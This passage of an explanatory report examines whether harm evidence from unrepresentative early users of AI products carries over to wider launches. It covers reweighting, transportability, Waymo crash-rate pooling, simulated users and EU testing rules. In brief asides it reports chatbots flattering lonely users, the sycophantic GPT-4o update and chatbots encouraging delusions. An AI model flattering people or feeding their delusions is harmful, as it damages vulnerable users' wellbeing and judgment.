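The comparison with AI is closest when a company gives a new version to a random slice of its existing users for a few days. An invited cohort can differ from the public much more than a random slice does, so the 7% is weak evidence about a launch to employees or paying subscribers. The formula also assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people come back. Wang and colleagues say this holds for most experiments they have seen, but a chatbot that flatters lonely people might well bring them back more often.

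## Can recruitment and reweighting correct the evidence?

In the simulated A/B tests, a simple correction removed nearly all of the error because even occasional users sometimes turned up. An invited cohort may include nobody from an important group, and that gap is much harder to correct. Companies can try to recruit a more representative first group, adjust the results afterwards, or do both.

An invented example shows how far recruitment and reweighting can correct the evidence. A chatbot's future users fall into three groups, and the company counts harms per 10,000 user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using the chatbot for a week.

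| Group | Share of early cohort | Share of target population | Harms per 10,000 user-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 10% | 70% | 1 |
| Enthusiasts | 90% | 29% | 2 |
| Vulnerable users | 0% | 1% | 200 |

The rate in the early cohort is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 2, or 1.9. After the expansion it will be 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 2 + 0.01 × 200, or 3.28. Vulnerable users will then be 1% of users but suffer 61% of the harm.

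### Choosing the first users

A company that admits people in the order they signed up gets the most eager ones first. A lottery among everyone on the waitlist fixes this, since the winners will resemble the applicants as a whole. The lottery also creates a comparison group, which the four-week ChatGPT trial lacked. If the winners are clearly lonelier than the losers after three months, the chatbot is probably the cause.

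A lottery still leaves out everyone who never applied. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes how people get into a medical trial. The investigators decide who is eligible and invite some of those people, and some of those invited agree to take part. Similarly, a company with a waitlist decides which countries and ages may join, some eligible people hear about the product, and some of those sign up. The lottery comes after these steps, so if 90% of the applicants are enthusiasts, about 90% of the winners will be too. According to *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019), a trial's results would carry over directly if its participants were a random sample of the target population, but lottery winners are a random sample only of the applicants.

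A company with an existing product can instead turn on a new feature for a random sample of its users, somewhat as Google did when it tested AI answers on some search traffic. This reaches people who would never have applied for early access, but it misses those who will join later because of the feature. Some of the chosen users will also ignore it.

With quotas, the company can set the mix of users directly. It might reserve 700 of 1,000 places for casual users, 290 for enthusiasts and 10 for vulnerable users, and keep recruiting until it has filled them. If it can't fill a quota, it at least knows which group is underrepresented.

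But quotas only control the characteristics the company thought of. The casual users who agree to test a chatbot may be more curious or more careful than those who don't. In 1948, pollsters wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, and people largely blamed quota-based polling, according to *Non-Representative Surveys*. The company also has to recognize who belongs in each group. It can ask people their age, but someone who will be in crisis in two months may not know it yet.

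A quota of 10 vulnerable users matches the target population but is too small to reveal much. If everyone tests the chatbot for ten weeks, those 10 people will suffer two harms on average, and there is a 14% chance that they will suffer none. The company can deliberately *oversample* the group, meaning that it recruits more of its members than their share of the population would justify. With 113 vulnerable testers, the average would be about 23 harms, enough for a fairly good estimate of the rate. (Whether a company may enrol vulnerable people when it expects to harm some of them is an ethical question that the statistics can't settle.)

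The number 113 comes from a standard rule in survey sampling. The overall estimate is most precise when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its share of the population times the standard deviation of the outcome in that group. For rare harms, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the rate, so the rule gives about 559 casual users, 328 enthusiasts and 113 vulnerable users out of 1,000. The estimate would be as precise as one from about 2,100 testers recruited in proportion to the population. The company must then give each vulnerable tester less weight, because the raw rate in this sample would be about 24 harms per 10,000 user-weeks, seven times the true rate.

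### Reweighting the results

A company that has already run its test can still reweight the results. It gives each tester a weight equal to their group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the early cohort. Each casual user gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.10, or 7, and each enthusiast gets 0.29 / 0.90, or about 0.32. The early cohort has no vulnerable users to weight.

With 1,000 testers, the weights add up to 990. The reweighted rate is (700 × 1 + 290 × 2) / 990, or 1.29 harms per 10,000 user-weeks. This is further from the true rate of 3.28 than the raw rate of 1.9.

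The arithmetic is correct, but the reweighted estimate is worse than the raw one. Enthusiasts come to harm twice as often as casual users, so having too many of them made the raw figure too high for the people it covered. Leaving out vulnerable users made it much too low for the whole population. These errors partly cancelled, and reweighting removed only the smaller one. The company could now truthfully say that its results reflected the right balance of casual users and enthusiasts, which would make the worse estimate more convincing.

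Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. Suppose tester *i* has outcome y_i and weight w_i. The weighted average is Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i. If the outcomes are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of this average is σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)². An ordinary average of *n* people has variance σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

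n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the example, the sum of the squared weights is 100 × 49 + 900 × 0.104, or about 4,993. The 1,000 testers therefore have an effective sample size of 990² / 4,993, or about 196. Recruiting another 9,000 enthusiasts would raise this only to about 200, but recruiting another 100 casual users would raise it to about 385.

### The Xbox election polls

Reweighting can work very well when the sample covers every important group. The best-known success is *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wei Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015), which used a poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console during the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters.

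The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. A large sample does not prevent this kind of error. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million replies to a postal survey and also predicted a landslide for the loser, because it had mostly polled its own subscribers and people who owned cars or telephones.

Wang and colleagues corrected the Xbox answers by *post-stratification*, which means dividing the population into cells, estimating the outcome in each, and averaging the estimates, weighted by cell size. If ŷ_j is the estimate for cell *j* and N_j is the number of people in it, the result is Σ N_j ŷ_j / Σ N_j. The reweighting in the three-group example is the same calculation with two cells.

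The researchers combined sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote into 176,256 cells. That left an average of two respondents per cell, far too few for a separate estimate in each. So they used a *multilevel* model, which bases the estimate for a cell with few respondents partly on data from similar cells. The estimate for an older woman in Ohio, for example, would draw partly on other women, other older people and other Ohioans. They took the size of each cell from 2008 exit polls, which would have been available before the 2012 vote.

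On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points. Among women aged 65 and over, who are probably rare among games console users, the estimate of his share was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the exit poll. The estimates did less well for small groups such as liberal Republicans, for whom the exit poll was also less reliable.

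Much of this success probably came from asking people their party and how they had voted four years earlier, which both predict a person's vote very well. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the movement in the polls during the campaign came from differences in how often Democrats and Republicans responded, and little from people changing their minds. Gelman explains that supporters of a candidate who is doing well are more likely to respond. Reports of AI harm could shift in the same way. If a newspaper describes a chatbot's hostile replies, more users may report their own, even if the chatbot is no more hostile than before.

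### Why rare harms are harder than votes

About half of American voters chose Obama, so every answer was informative. A thousand answers from an evenly divided group give its vote share to within about 3 points. Harms are much rarer in the three-group example, where 1,000 testers would experience about 1.9 in ten weeks, so almost all of them would report no harm.

The reweighted estimate is even less reliable because most of it depends on the 100 casual users. In ten weeks they would suffer 0.1 harms on average, so there is a 90% chance of seeing none. Even if the company measured the enthusiasts' rate exactly, the reweighted estimate would be about 0.6 with no harms among the casual users and about 7.7 with one. The company could not get a figure close to 1.29, the method's average result. If it saw no harms among the casual users, it could only say with 95% confidence that their rate was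 below about 30 per 10,000 user-weeks.

A small missing group also matters much less in an election poll than in the chatbot's launch. Leaving out 1% of voters can change the poll's result by at most about 1 percentage point. The missing 1% of the chatbot's users account for most of the harm, because their rate of harm is 100 to 200 times that of the other groups.

Pollsters also had two advantages that AI companies usually lack. Exit polls from the previous election gave them a good idea of who would vote, and the official count let them check their estimate. A company launching a new product can only guess who will use it, and it may never learn the true rate of harm because some of the people harmed won't report it.

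### When does a result carry over?

Post-stratification is easiest with a few groups. When there are many characteristics to adjust for, a company can instead weight participants by the inverse of their odds of taking part. Dahabreh and colleagues combine data on participants with a sample of non-participants from the target population. They then estimate the chance *p* that a person with given characteristics took part, and give each participant a weight of (1 − *p*) / *p*.

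In the three-group example, the company could combine its 1,000 testers with a survey of 1,000 likely future users. The casual users would include 100 testers and 700 people from the survey, so *p* would be 1/8 and the weight would be 7, as before. The vulnerable users would include 10 people from the survey but no testers, so *p* would be zero and the formula would require dividing by zero.

Dahabreh and colleagues also set out the conditions under which a result carries over. For a staged launch, they come to roughly this:

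1. Later users get the same product as the testers.
2. Taking part in the test does not itself change what happens to people.
3. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, testers and later users have the same average risk.
4. Every combination of those characteristics in the target population had some chance of appearing in the test.

(Two further conditions concern random assignment within the trial, so they matter only when a company compares two versions of a product.)

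AI launches often fail to meet these conditions. OpenAI changed DALL·E 2's filters between stages, and people may behave better when they know that staff are reading their conversations. OpenAI's employees also had a reason to behave well that later users of the same age lacked. A company can't correct for such a difference if it hasn't recorded it.

Dahabreh and colleagues call the assumption of equal risk strong and untestable, but add that outcomes in the target population can help check it if they become available. A company gets such outcomes after every expansion. It could write down its reweighted prediction before admitting the next group, then compare it with what happens. If the prediction fails at 10,000 users, the company would have good reason not to rely on the same method for 10 million.

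An early launch that restricts who can join can sometimes still support wider conclusions. Results from a single suburb may apply elsewhere if location makes no difference once the company has accounted for traffic, weather and road layout. Waymo's record in Chandler could therefore be evidence about a similar dry suburb in another state.

Dahabreh and colleagues tried their methods on a trial of heart surgery from the 1970s. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery or medical treatment alone. Among the trial patients in the analysis, surgery reduced the risk of death within ten years by 3.0 percentage points. After adjustment, the estimated reduction for patients who declined randomization was between 1.3 and 1.9 points, depending on the method. All of these estimates were compatible with no effect. The adjustment changed little because the two groups were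 similar.

Their simulations are more troubling because selection mattered much more in them. In one set, they drew about 200 participants from a cohort of 10,000, and the true effect of the treatment on non-participants was just under 1. The unadjusted trial result was typically off by about 0.94. Weighting by the odds of participation removed almost all of the systematic error but made the result so variable that it was typically off by 1.17. With about 1,000 participants, the weighted result was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.66 compared with 0.78 for the unweighted result.

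Predicting each person's outcome from their characteristics and averaging over the target population did much better, with a typical error of 0.29 for 200 participants. But Dahabreh and colleagues had given the method the right form of equation, which a company studying a new harm would not know. *Doubly robust* methods combine this prediction with weighting and are reliable in large samples if either the prediction model or the weighting model is right. None of these methods can supply the missing outcomes if a kind of person never took part.

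### Bounds for the people left out

*Transportability without positivity* (2023) compares three ways of dealing with a group that a study does not cover. Researchers can limit their conclusion to the people the study covers, assume that the characteristic defining the missing group makes no difference, or bring in outside information about that group. The paper also discusses calculating the lowest and highest overall results that the missing group could produce.

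In the three-group example, casual users and enthusiasts together contribute 1.28 harms per 10,000 user-weeks to the overall rate. If *r* is the unknown rate among vulnerable users, the total is 1.28 + 0.01*r*. The total would be 1.28 if no vulnerable user ever came to harm, and 101.28 if every one of them came to harm every week (*r* = 10,000). The true rate of 3.28 lies between these bounds, but the range is wide enough to include almost any rate the company might fear.

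Outside information can narrow the range. Suppose clinicians who have studied similar products think *r* lies between 20 and 500. The total would then be between 1.48 and 6.28. The company should say that this range depends on the clinicians' judgment, because none of its own testers were vulnerable.

A company can also work backwards from the highest average rate it would accept. If the limit is 2 harms per 10,000 user-weeks, *r* must be no higher than 72, or 36 times the enthusiasts' rate. The company can then ask a psychiatrist whether *r* is likely to exceed 72, which is more useful than asking whether the chatbot is safe. A limit on the average may be the wrong standard, though, because 1% of users would still suffer 36% of the harm if *r* were 72.

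These calculations treat the rates in the covered groups as known, which they rarely are. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) suggests dividing the target population into people who are well represented in a study, underrepresented or not represented at all. The method estimates the result for the well-represented group from the data, then tests how the overall answer changes under different assumptions about everyone else. In the chatbot example, a cautious company would also test different assumptions about the casual users, because only 100 testers represent that 70% of the population.

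Extending a trend from the covered people to the uncovered ones requires a further assumption. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) gives the example of a trial that admits only HIV patients whose count of a type of immune cell is above or below a certain level. Even if researchers knew exactly how the effect of treatment changed with the cell count inside that range, they could infer nothing about the effect outside it from that alone.

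### Predicting crash rates in new cities

Each new city is an uncovered stratum for a driverless-car company. The location-adjusted human benchmark does not help predict the cars' own crash rate there. Doyeon Jang, whose classification of federal crash reports appeared earlier, has proposed a model to predict that rate for insurers who have to set a price before the cars arrive.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. The data include minor crashes and crashes that were another driver's fault, so the rates are much higher than the police-reportable rates in the IIHS study.

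The model relies on *partial pooling*, a compromise between treating every city separately and treating them all as one. The simplest version blends each city's own crash rate with the overall average of 5.59 per million miles. The city's own rate gets a weight of Z = w / (w + K), where w is the city's mileage. K is large when rates vary much more within a city than between cities.

| City | Own crashes per million miles | Weight on own rate | Blended estimate |
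|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive in a city before its own record counted for half of the estimate. Even Phoenix had only about 47 million miles in this period.

Blending should reduce the average error across cities, but it could hide a dangerous city. Austin had by far the highest rate, yet its blended estimate is about the same as that of Los Angeles. If Austin's 74 crashes were independent events and chance were the only source of error, its true rate would probably be between about 8 and 13. Jang's weights allow for more variation than that. Austin's rate may also be overstated, because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of all Waymo's miles up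 to December 2025, and that share is probably too low for a city where service was growing quickly. Someone deciding whether to expand in Austin should still look at the unblended figure.

Jang then tested whether the crash rate in one city could be predicted from the other three. According to the abstract, partial pooling beat "no pooling", but the comparison model actually treated all cities as a single pool. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. Applying that rate to Phoenix would imply about 345 crashes there, but there were 134. Partial pooling does better largely because it allows for differences between cities.

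The more ambitious part of the model is meant to identify which cities resemble each other. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small cells and described each by its roads, population, land use and human crash history, then trained a neural network to place cells with similar human crash rates close together. By this measure, Boston is very similar to San Francisco, scoring 0.87 out of 1.

So far, on the four cities with data, the model that used the learned similarities has predicted no better than one that ignored similarity. For example, Phoenix and Austin had the highest similarity of any pair, 0.91, but the lowest and highest crash rates.

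Jang argues that four cities are too few for a fair test and estimates that it would take about twelve to detect an advantage reliably. That estimate comes from simulated cities in which the learned similarities were correct by construction, so it isn't evidence that the advantage exists. Jang also warns that the measure may miss risks peculiar to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles, the kinds of situations in which Waymo's cars later failed.

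The predictions for new cities also look too low:

| New city | Median prediction, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |

All three medians are well below the 2.90 that Waymo recorded in Phoenix, its best city, probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. Including that effect for the version involved in about 99% of the crashes would multiply the predictions by about six and raise the medians to between 4 and 7, which is within the observed range. The wide intervals are more informative than the medians. For Miami, the highest plausible rate is about 250 times the lowest, so the model would be of very little help in deciding whether to launch there.

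### Simulated users

A language model could simulate the people missing from a test. Simulated users are cheap, and bad advice given to them harms no real person. In the Oxford medical trial, however, simulated patients were a poor guide to the human participants. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated and human users were still scarce. Two larger comparisons appeared in 2026.

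Both used τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or processing a return. Normally another language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. They tended to give all the necessary details at once, stay polite and respond calmly to mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". With GPT-4o as the customer, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people.

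A more capable model or a better prompt doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small experiment, they told one model how real customers behave. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

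*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether simulators represent some people better than others. The researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and gave them 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users would be 50%.

The agent's average success rate was 50.6% among Americans who spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated figure. It was 39.4% among speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 33.4% among those speakers aged 55 and over, though there were only 22 of them. A company that relied on the simulation would have overestimated how well the agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English.

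Even an accurate average can hide large errors on individual tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the tasks where it always failed with simulated users, and with only 39.0% on the tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Some of this is probably chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. An agent that can do a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. But the errors go in both directions, so a company can't correct its simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

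The human customers in both studies were also playing a role, and someone who has really lost a suitcase may be much angrier. Customer service is very different from the harms for which simulation is most attractive, such as a chatbot's harmful response to someone who is suicidal.

Researchers have built simulators for those harms too. VERA-MH is a test in which language models play people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health, some of them at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read the conversations and rated how much at risk each simulated person seemed. Their ratings matched the level the designers intended 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinicians saw less risk than intended. They rated the simulated people's style of communication as "somewhat realistic", the middle of the scale.

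A later paper, *VERA-MH* (2026), cautions against reading much into such ratings, because it isn't clear what a realistic conversation with a chatbot should look like. It also warns that simulated people may reproduce stereotypes. A simulation can also leave some strata uncovered. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) lists only 10 simulated people and says the designers left out young people at first to keep the test simpler.

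Simulated users are more useful for finding faults than for measuring how often they occur. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users designed to stress the chatbots rather than to reproduce the full variety of real patients. Such a test can show that a chatbot encourages a delusion over a long conversation, so the company can fix the fault before real users encounter it. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates how a vulnerable user changes over a long series of conversations, leaves to future work whether its findings hold when experts play the same roles and, where ethical, in real conversations.

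Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This is a sensible way to test a shopping assistant, but it is harder to arrange with people in crisis. Even with a perfect simulator, the company would still need to estimate how often its real users have conversations like the simulated ones, just as it does after red-teaming.

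## When is an unrepresentative first group justified, and what may be concluded from it?

Companies can't yet reliably simulate people in crisis, and recruiting such people to try an unproven chatbot would be hard to defend. A company therefore usually has to start with other people, deliberately making its first group unrepresentative. Although there are good reasons for this choice, the results apply only to that group.

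### The case for a selected first group

Someone who joins a pilot after reading a plain account of its risks has agreed to run them. A person who opens a search engine and finds an AI answer at the top hasn't agreed to anything. (This justifies a selected group only if the company tells people that they are testing something, which Microsoft reportedly did not do in India.)

Vetting matters most when a product could help someone do serious damage, which is why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to approved organizations in 2026. If attackers had such a model in its first week, better filters in the second month would not undo any damage already done.

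Expert testers also tend to write more useful reports. A security engineer can often say which instruction caused a failure and how to repeat it, while an ordinary user may know only that something odd happened.

Finally, many early faults affect everybody. Suppose a new chatbot shows one user in 200, whoever they are, parts of a stranger's conversation. A test with 1,000 healthy adults has a better than 99% chance of revealing the fault. Adding ten people at risk of suicide would barely raise that chance, but it would expose them to a product whose simplest faults nobody has found yet. Similarly, a self-driving car that brakes for shadows will do so in a dry suburb too, where the mistake is less likely to hurt anyone than on a crowded street.

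Medicine works in much the same way. Researchers usually give a new drug first to a few healthy volunteers, starting with a low dose and raising it in steps. These volunteers are a poor guide to how the drug will affect an 80-year-old with failing kidneys, but they are more likely to recover from an unexpected reaction. Their symptoms are also easier to interpret, because no existing illness could be causing them. Many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people, so the first participants are patients, who might also benefit.

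But after testing a drug on healthy volunteers, drug companies run further trials in patients before selling it, and even those trials can miss a lot, as they did for patients on spironolactone in Ontario. An AI company that goes from 1,000 subscribers to the whole public has skipped the equivalent of the trials in patients.

Consent also covers fewer of the people at risk in an AI launch than in a drug trial. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the person who takes it, but a driverless car can hit a pedestrian who never agreed to the test, however well the company informed its riders.

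### The case against it

When people outside the first group get the product, they are in effect its next test subjects, because nobody has measured the risk for people like them. They have fewer protections than the volunteers did, since they have signed no consent form, the company's staff can't watch them as closely, and they don't know that they are the first people like themselves to use it.

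Keeping a vulnerable group out of a test can postpone the risk to its members without reducing it. For many years researchers kept pregnant women out of most drug trials to protect them, so doctors had to treat pregnant patients with little evidence about which drugs were safe.

The first users also influence what the company fixes. If most early complaints come from programmers, engineers will spend their time on the faults that bother programmers, and the product may improve for that group but not for other users.

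A good early record also makes it harder to stop expanding. Managers who want to expand can cite figures, while those who want to wait have none for the people they are worried about. OpenAI was in roughly this position before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when users had rated it well and expert testers had expressed only a vague unease. Revenue and competition usually push towards expansion too.

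These objections are strong, and they show that a company needs another stage between its volunteers and general availability, but not that the first group should be representative. Admitting vulnerable people in the first week would mean harming some of them to learn how to protect the rest.

### Limiting harm and estimating risk

The two cases conflict only if the same group must be used both to limit harm while the product is unfinished and to estimate how much harm the next group will suffer. Careful, well-informed people who are hard to hurt are ideal for limiting harm, but those same traits make them poor subjects for estimating risk.

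A company can separate the two purposes by using different groups in turn. It might spend two months with 1,000 volunteers and fix the problems they find. It could then invite 3,000 people chosen at random from those it plans to admit next, with staff ready to help if something goes wrong. If none of them came to serious harm, the company could say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious harm was below about one in 1,000 over the period of the test.

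That would still allow for 100,000 serious cases among 100 million users, so it wouldn't prove the system safe. The estimate would also be too low if the company didn't hear of some harms or if the extra help prevented others. But it would at least be based on people roughly representative of those users, unlike the volunteers' record.

A selected group is much harder to justify when it excludes the people the product is for. A company that tests an AI companion for people over 80 on its own engineers will learn whether it runs, but little about how well it works for its intended users.

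### An economic model of beta testing

Developers often say that they have to launch a product to find out what is wrong with it. Sam Altman has said that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote this remark and use a mathematical model to ask how large the first launch should be. It has two periods:

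1. In the first, a developer releases a product to μ₁ users out of a population of N. The release may or may not produce information about how harmful the product is.
2. In the second, the developer or a regulator uses whatever information there is to decide whether to release the product to everyone or withdraw it.

The product can harm both its users and everyone else, and the harm to everyone else grows with the number of users. The chance that the first release produces information is (μ₁/κ)^α, where μ₁ is the number of users in that release, κ is the number that guarantees an answer, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how likely a small test is to produce information. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test with 100 people has a 10% chance of producing information and a test with 2,500 has a 50% chance.

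Each extra tester makes the test more likely to produce an answer but adds to the harm in the first period. If the product is too risky to release to everyone at once, the best test size is κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ is the expected benefit per person of making an informed decision later, divided by the expected net harm of letting one more person use the product now. In the example, if ΛN is 10,000, the best test has 2,500 people.

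An unregulated developer would choose a larger test. It counts only the small part of the wider harm that it suffers, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic than society. Both factors raise its value of Λ. If that value were 1.6 times society's, the developer would test the product on 6,400 people. In the second period, it would also release some moderately harmful products that a regulator would withdraw.

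Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that a regulator should limit the size of the test and then approve or withdraw the product. Taxes on harm don't work as well, because the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles used an earlier version of the model and reached a different recommendation. They found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and favoured compulsory testing combined with liability for harm. Developers in that version also chose how novel to make their products, and approval alone still left them with a reason to take too much risk. The policy advice therefore depends a good deal on what the model includes.

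Both the 2023 and 2025 versions assume that what happens to the test group holds for everyone. In the 2023 version, any test, however small, perfectly reveals the harm to others, so the best test is as small as possible, though a footnote mentions that larger tests could reveal more. The 2025 version is more realistic, since a test can fail to produce information and some uncertainty remains even when it succeeds. But all households in the model are identical. The chance of learning something depends on how many people take part and not on who they are, so in the model 2,500 employees are as informative as 2,500 people chosen by lottery.

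Suppose we change the model slightly, so that a product gives each user a benefit worth 1. For 99% of people, it is equally likely to do no harm or harm worth 3. For the other 1%, it is equally likely to do no harm or harm worth 300. The company tests it only on people from the 99% and finds no harm.

If everyone were identical, the regulator should now approve the product. But if the untested 1% still have a 50% chance of serious harm, they face an expected harm of 150 each, or 1.5 when averaged over the whole population, which is more than the benefit. Approval would be worthwhile on average only if the good result reduced that chance to below about 33%. It might do so if the same fault would harm both groups. If something peculiar to the 1% puts them at risk, the result is no reason to lower the estimate.

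The argument for having someone other than the developer decide still holds after this change. A developer that bears little of the harm also has little reason to look for the 1%.

### What the rules require

American guidance recommends representative testing, but it isn't binding. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. In Measure 2.2 of NIST's *Measure*, the part of the accompanying playbook that covers testing, evaluations with human subjects should be "representative of the relevant population", which NIST explains as the population in the context where people will use the system. For a staged launch, that should mean the people who are about to get the product, not those who already have it.

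The playbook suggests that organizations compare intended users with actual users, report results separately for groups such as age bands or regions, and set thresholds that trigger an alert when data are not representative enough. myctrl.tools' *MP-1.2-002* reproduces a similar instruction for generative AI that also covers people who take part in organized public feedback.

NIST concedes that it is often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to test a system in all the conditions in which people will use it. Elsewhere in the playbook, it advises organizations to document how the test setting differed from real use, how far the results generalize, and which risks they will not or cannot measure. A company that followed this advice would have to write down which strata its testers did not cover, which may be more useful than a general promise to find diverse testers.

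The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on real-world testing apply only to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. They usually don't cover a general chatbot. Under *Article 60*, a company may test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market if a national authority approves its plan. The plan must state, among other things, the test's population, area and duration. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six.

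Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires participants' informed consent before the test begins. The Act also lets them withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data.

These rules mainly protect the participants. A company has to say whom it will test the system on, but Article 60 doesn't require it to show that those people resemble later users. The European Commission is supposed to specify the plan's details and could add this requirement. The protections may make the results less representative. Cautious people are more likely to refuse consent, and if those who have a bad experience withdraw and have their data deleted, the remaining data will make the test look better than it was. A company should at least report how many people withdrew.

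Article 72 covers the period after launch, when people who were missing from the test begin to use the system. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The data could show that an earlier assumption was false, but only after the new group has been exposed to the risk.

The start of these duties has moved. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Article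 72 covers only high-risk systems, so its duties will presumably begin on those dates too.

The same regulation widened the scope for testing on real people. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* now lets member states allow it for a further list of products, including motor vehicles. Companies can also test in regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings supervised by a regulator. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) notes that critics question how effective these will be.

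### Reports from people who are not users

AI can harm people who don't use it, including fraud victims, job applicants ranked by software, and users' families. A man whose wife has come to believe a chatbot's flattery may notice the problem long before she does.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to hear from such people. Anyone affected by a particular AI system, including users' relatives and patients whose doctors use it, could report a bad experience with it. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government body could run the scheme. Whoever ran it would pool the reports, look for patterns, and act when a pattern met certain conditions.

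Pooling reports can reveal which group is at risk. Doctors first described heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination as a problem among patients in general. Researchers later analysed the reports in VAERS, the American database of vaccine side effects, and found that the added risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

If nobody analyses complaints together, a pattern across them can go unnoticed even when each one gets a response. According to Dai and colleagues, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which have to respond, but doesn't itself analyse them together.

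Social media can do some of this work, but problems that make entertaining posts get more attention there. Dai and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o update, which users mocked on Twitter until OpenAI withdrew it, with Reddit reports of people who seemed to develop spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. National magazines covered those reports, but OpenAI made no comparable response. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were probably also harder to fix.

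Reports can't be converted directly into rates, because some people are much more likely to report a problem than others. Suppose a company receives 40 reports from subscribers and 10 from users' relatives. If half of the affected subscribers report the problem but only one in 20 affected relatives does, the problem affected 80 subscribers and 200 relatives, even though the relatives sent fewer reports.

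Fraud victims will rarely contact a scheme tied to one system, because they can't tell which chatbot, if any, wrote the message. The scheme will work much better for patients and job applicants if someone tells them the system is in use.

### A model argument for a safety case

In one example, Dai and colleagues imagine a hospital that collects reports about an AI scribe, a program that writes up a doctor's notes from an appointment. The same product can illustrate how to use evidence from an unrepresentative first group in a safety case. The figures here are invented.

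Forty doctors volunteer to try the scribe and use it in 12,000 appointments. Reviewers compare the notes with recordings and find 60 serious errors in the drafts, such as a wrong dose. The doctors corrected 54 of them, so six remained in the finished notes. The company now wants to offer the scribe to 400 more doctors, and the hospitals will accept no more than one serious error per 1,000 finished notes. The argument might run as follows:

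1. The claim covers only what the company observed. In appointments with English-speaking adults, the volunteers' finished notes had 0.5 serious errors per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.1.
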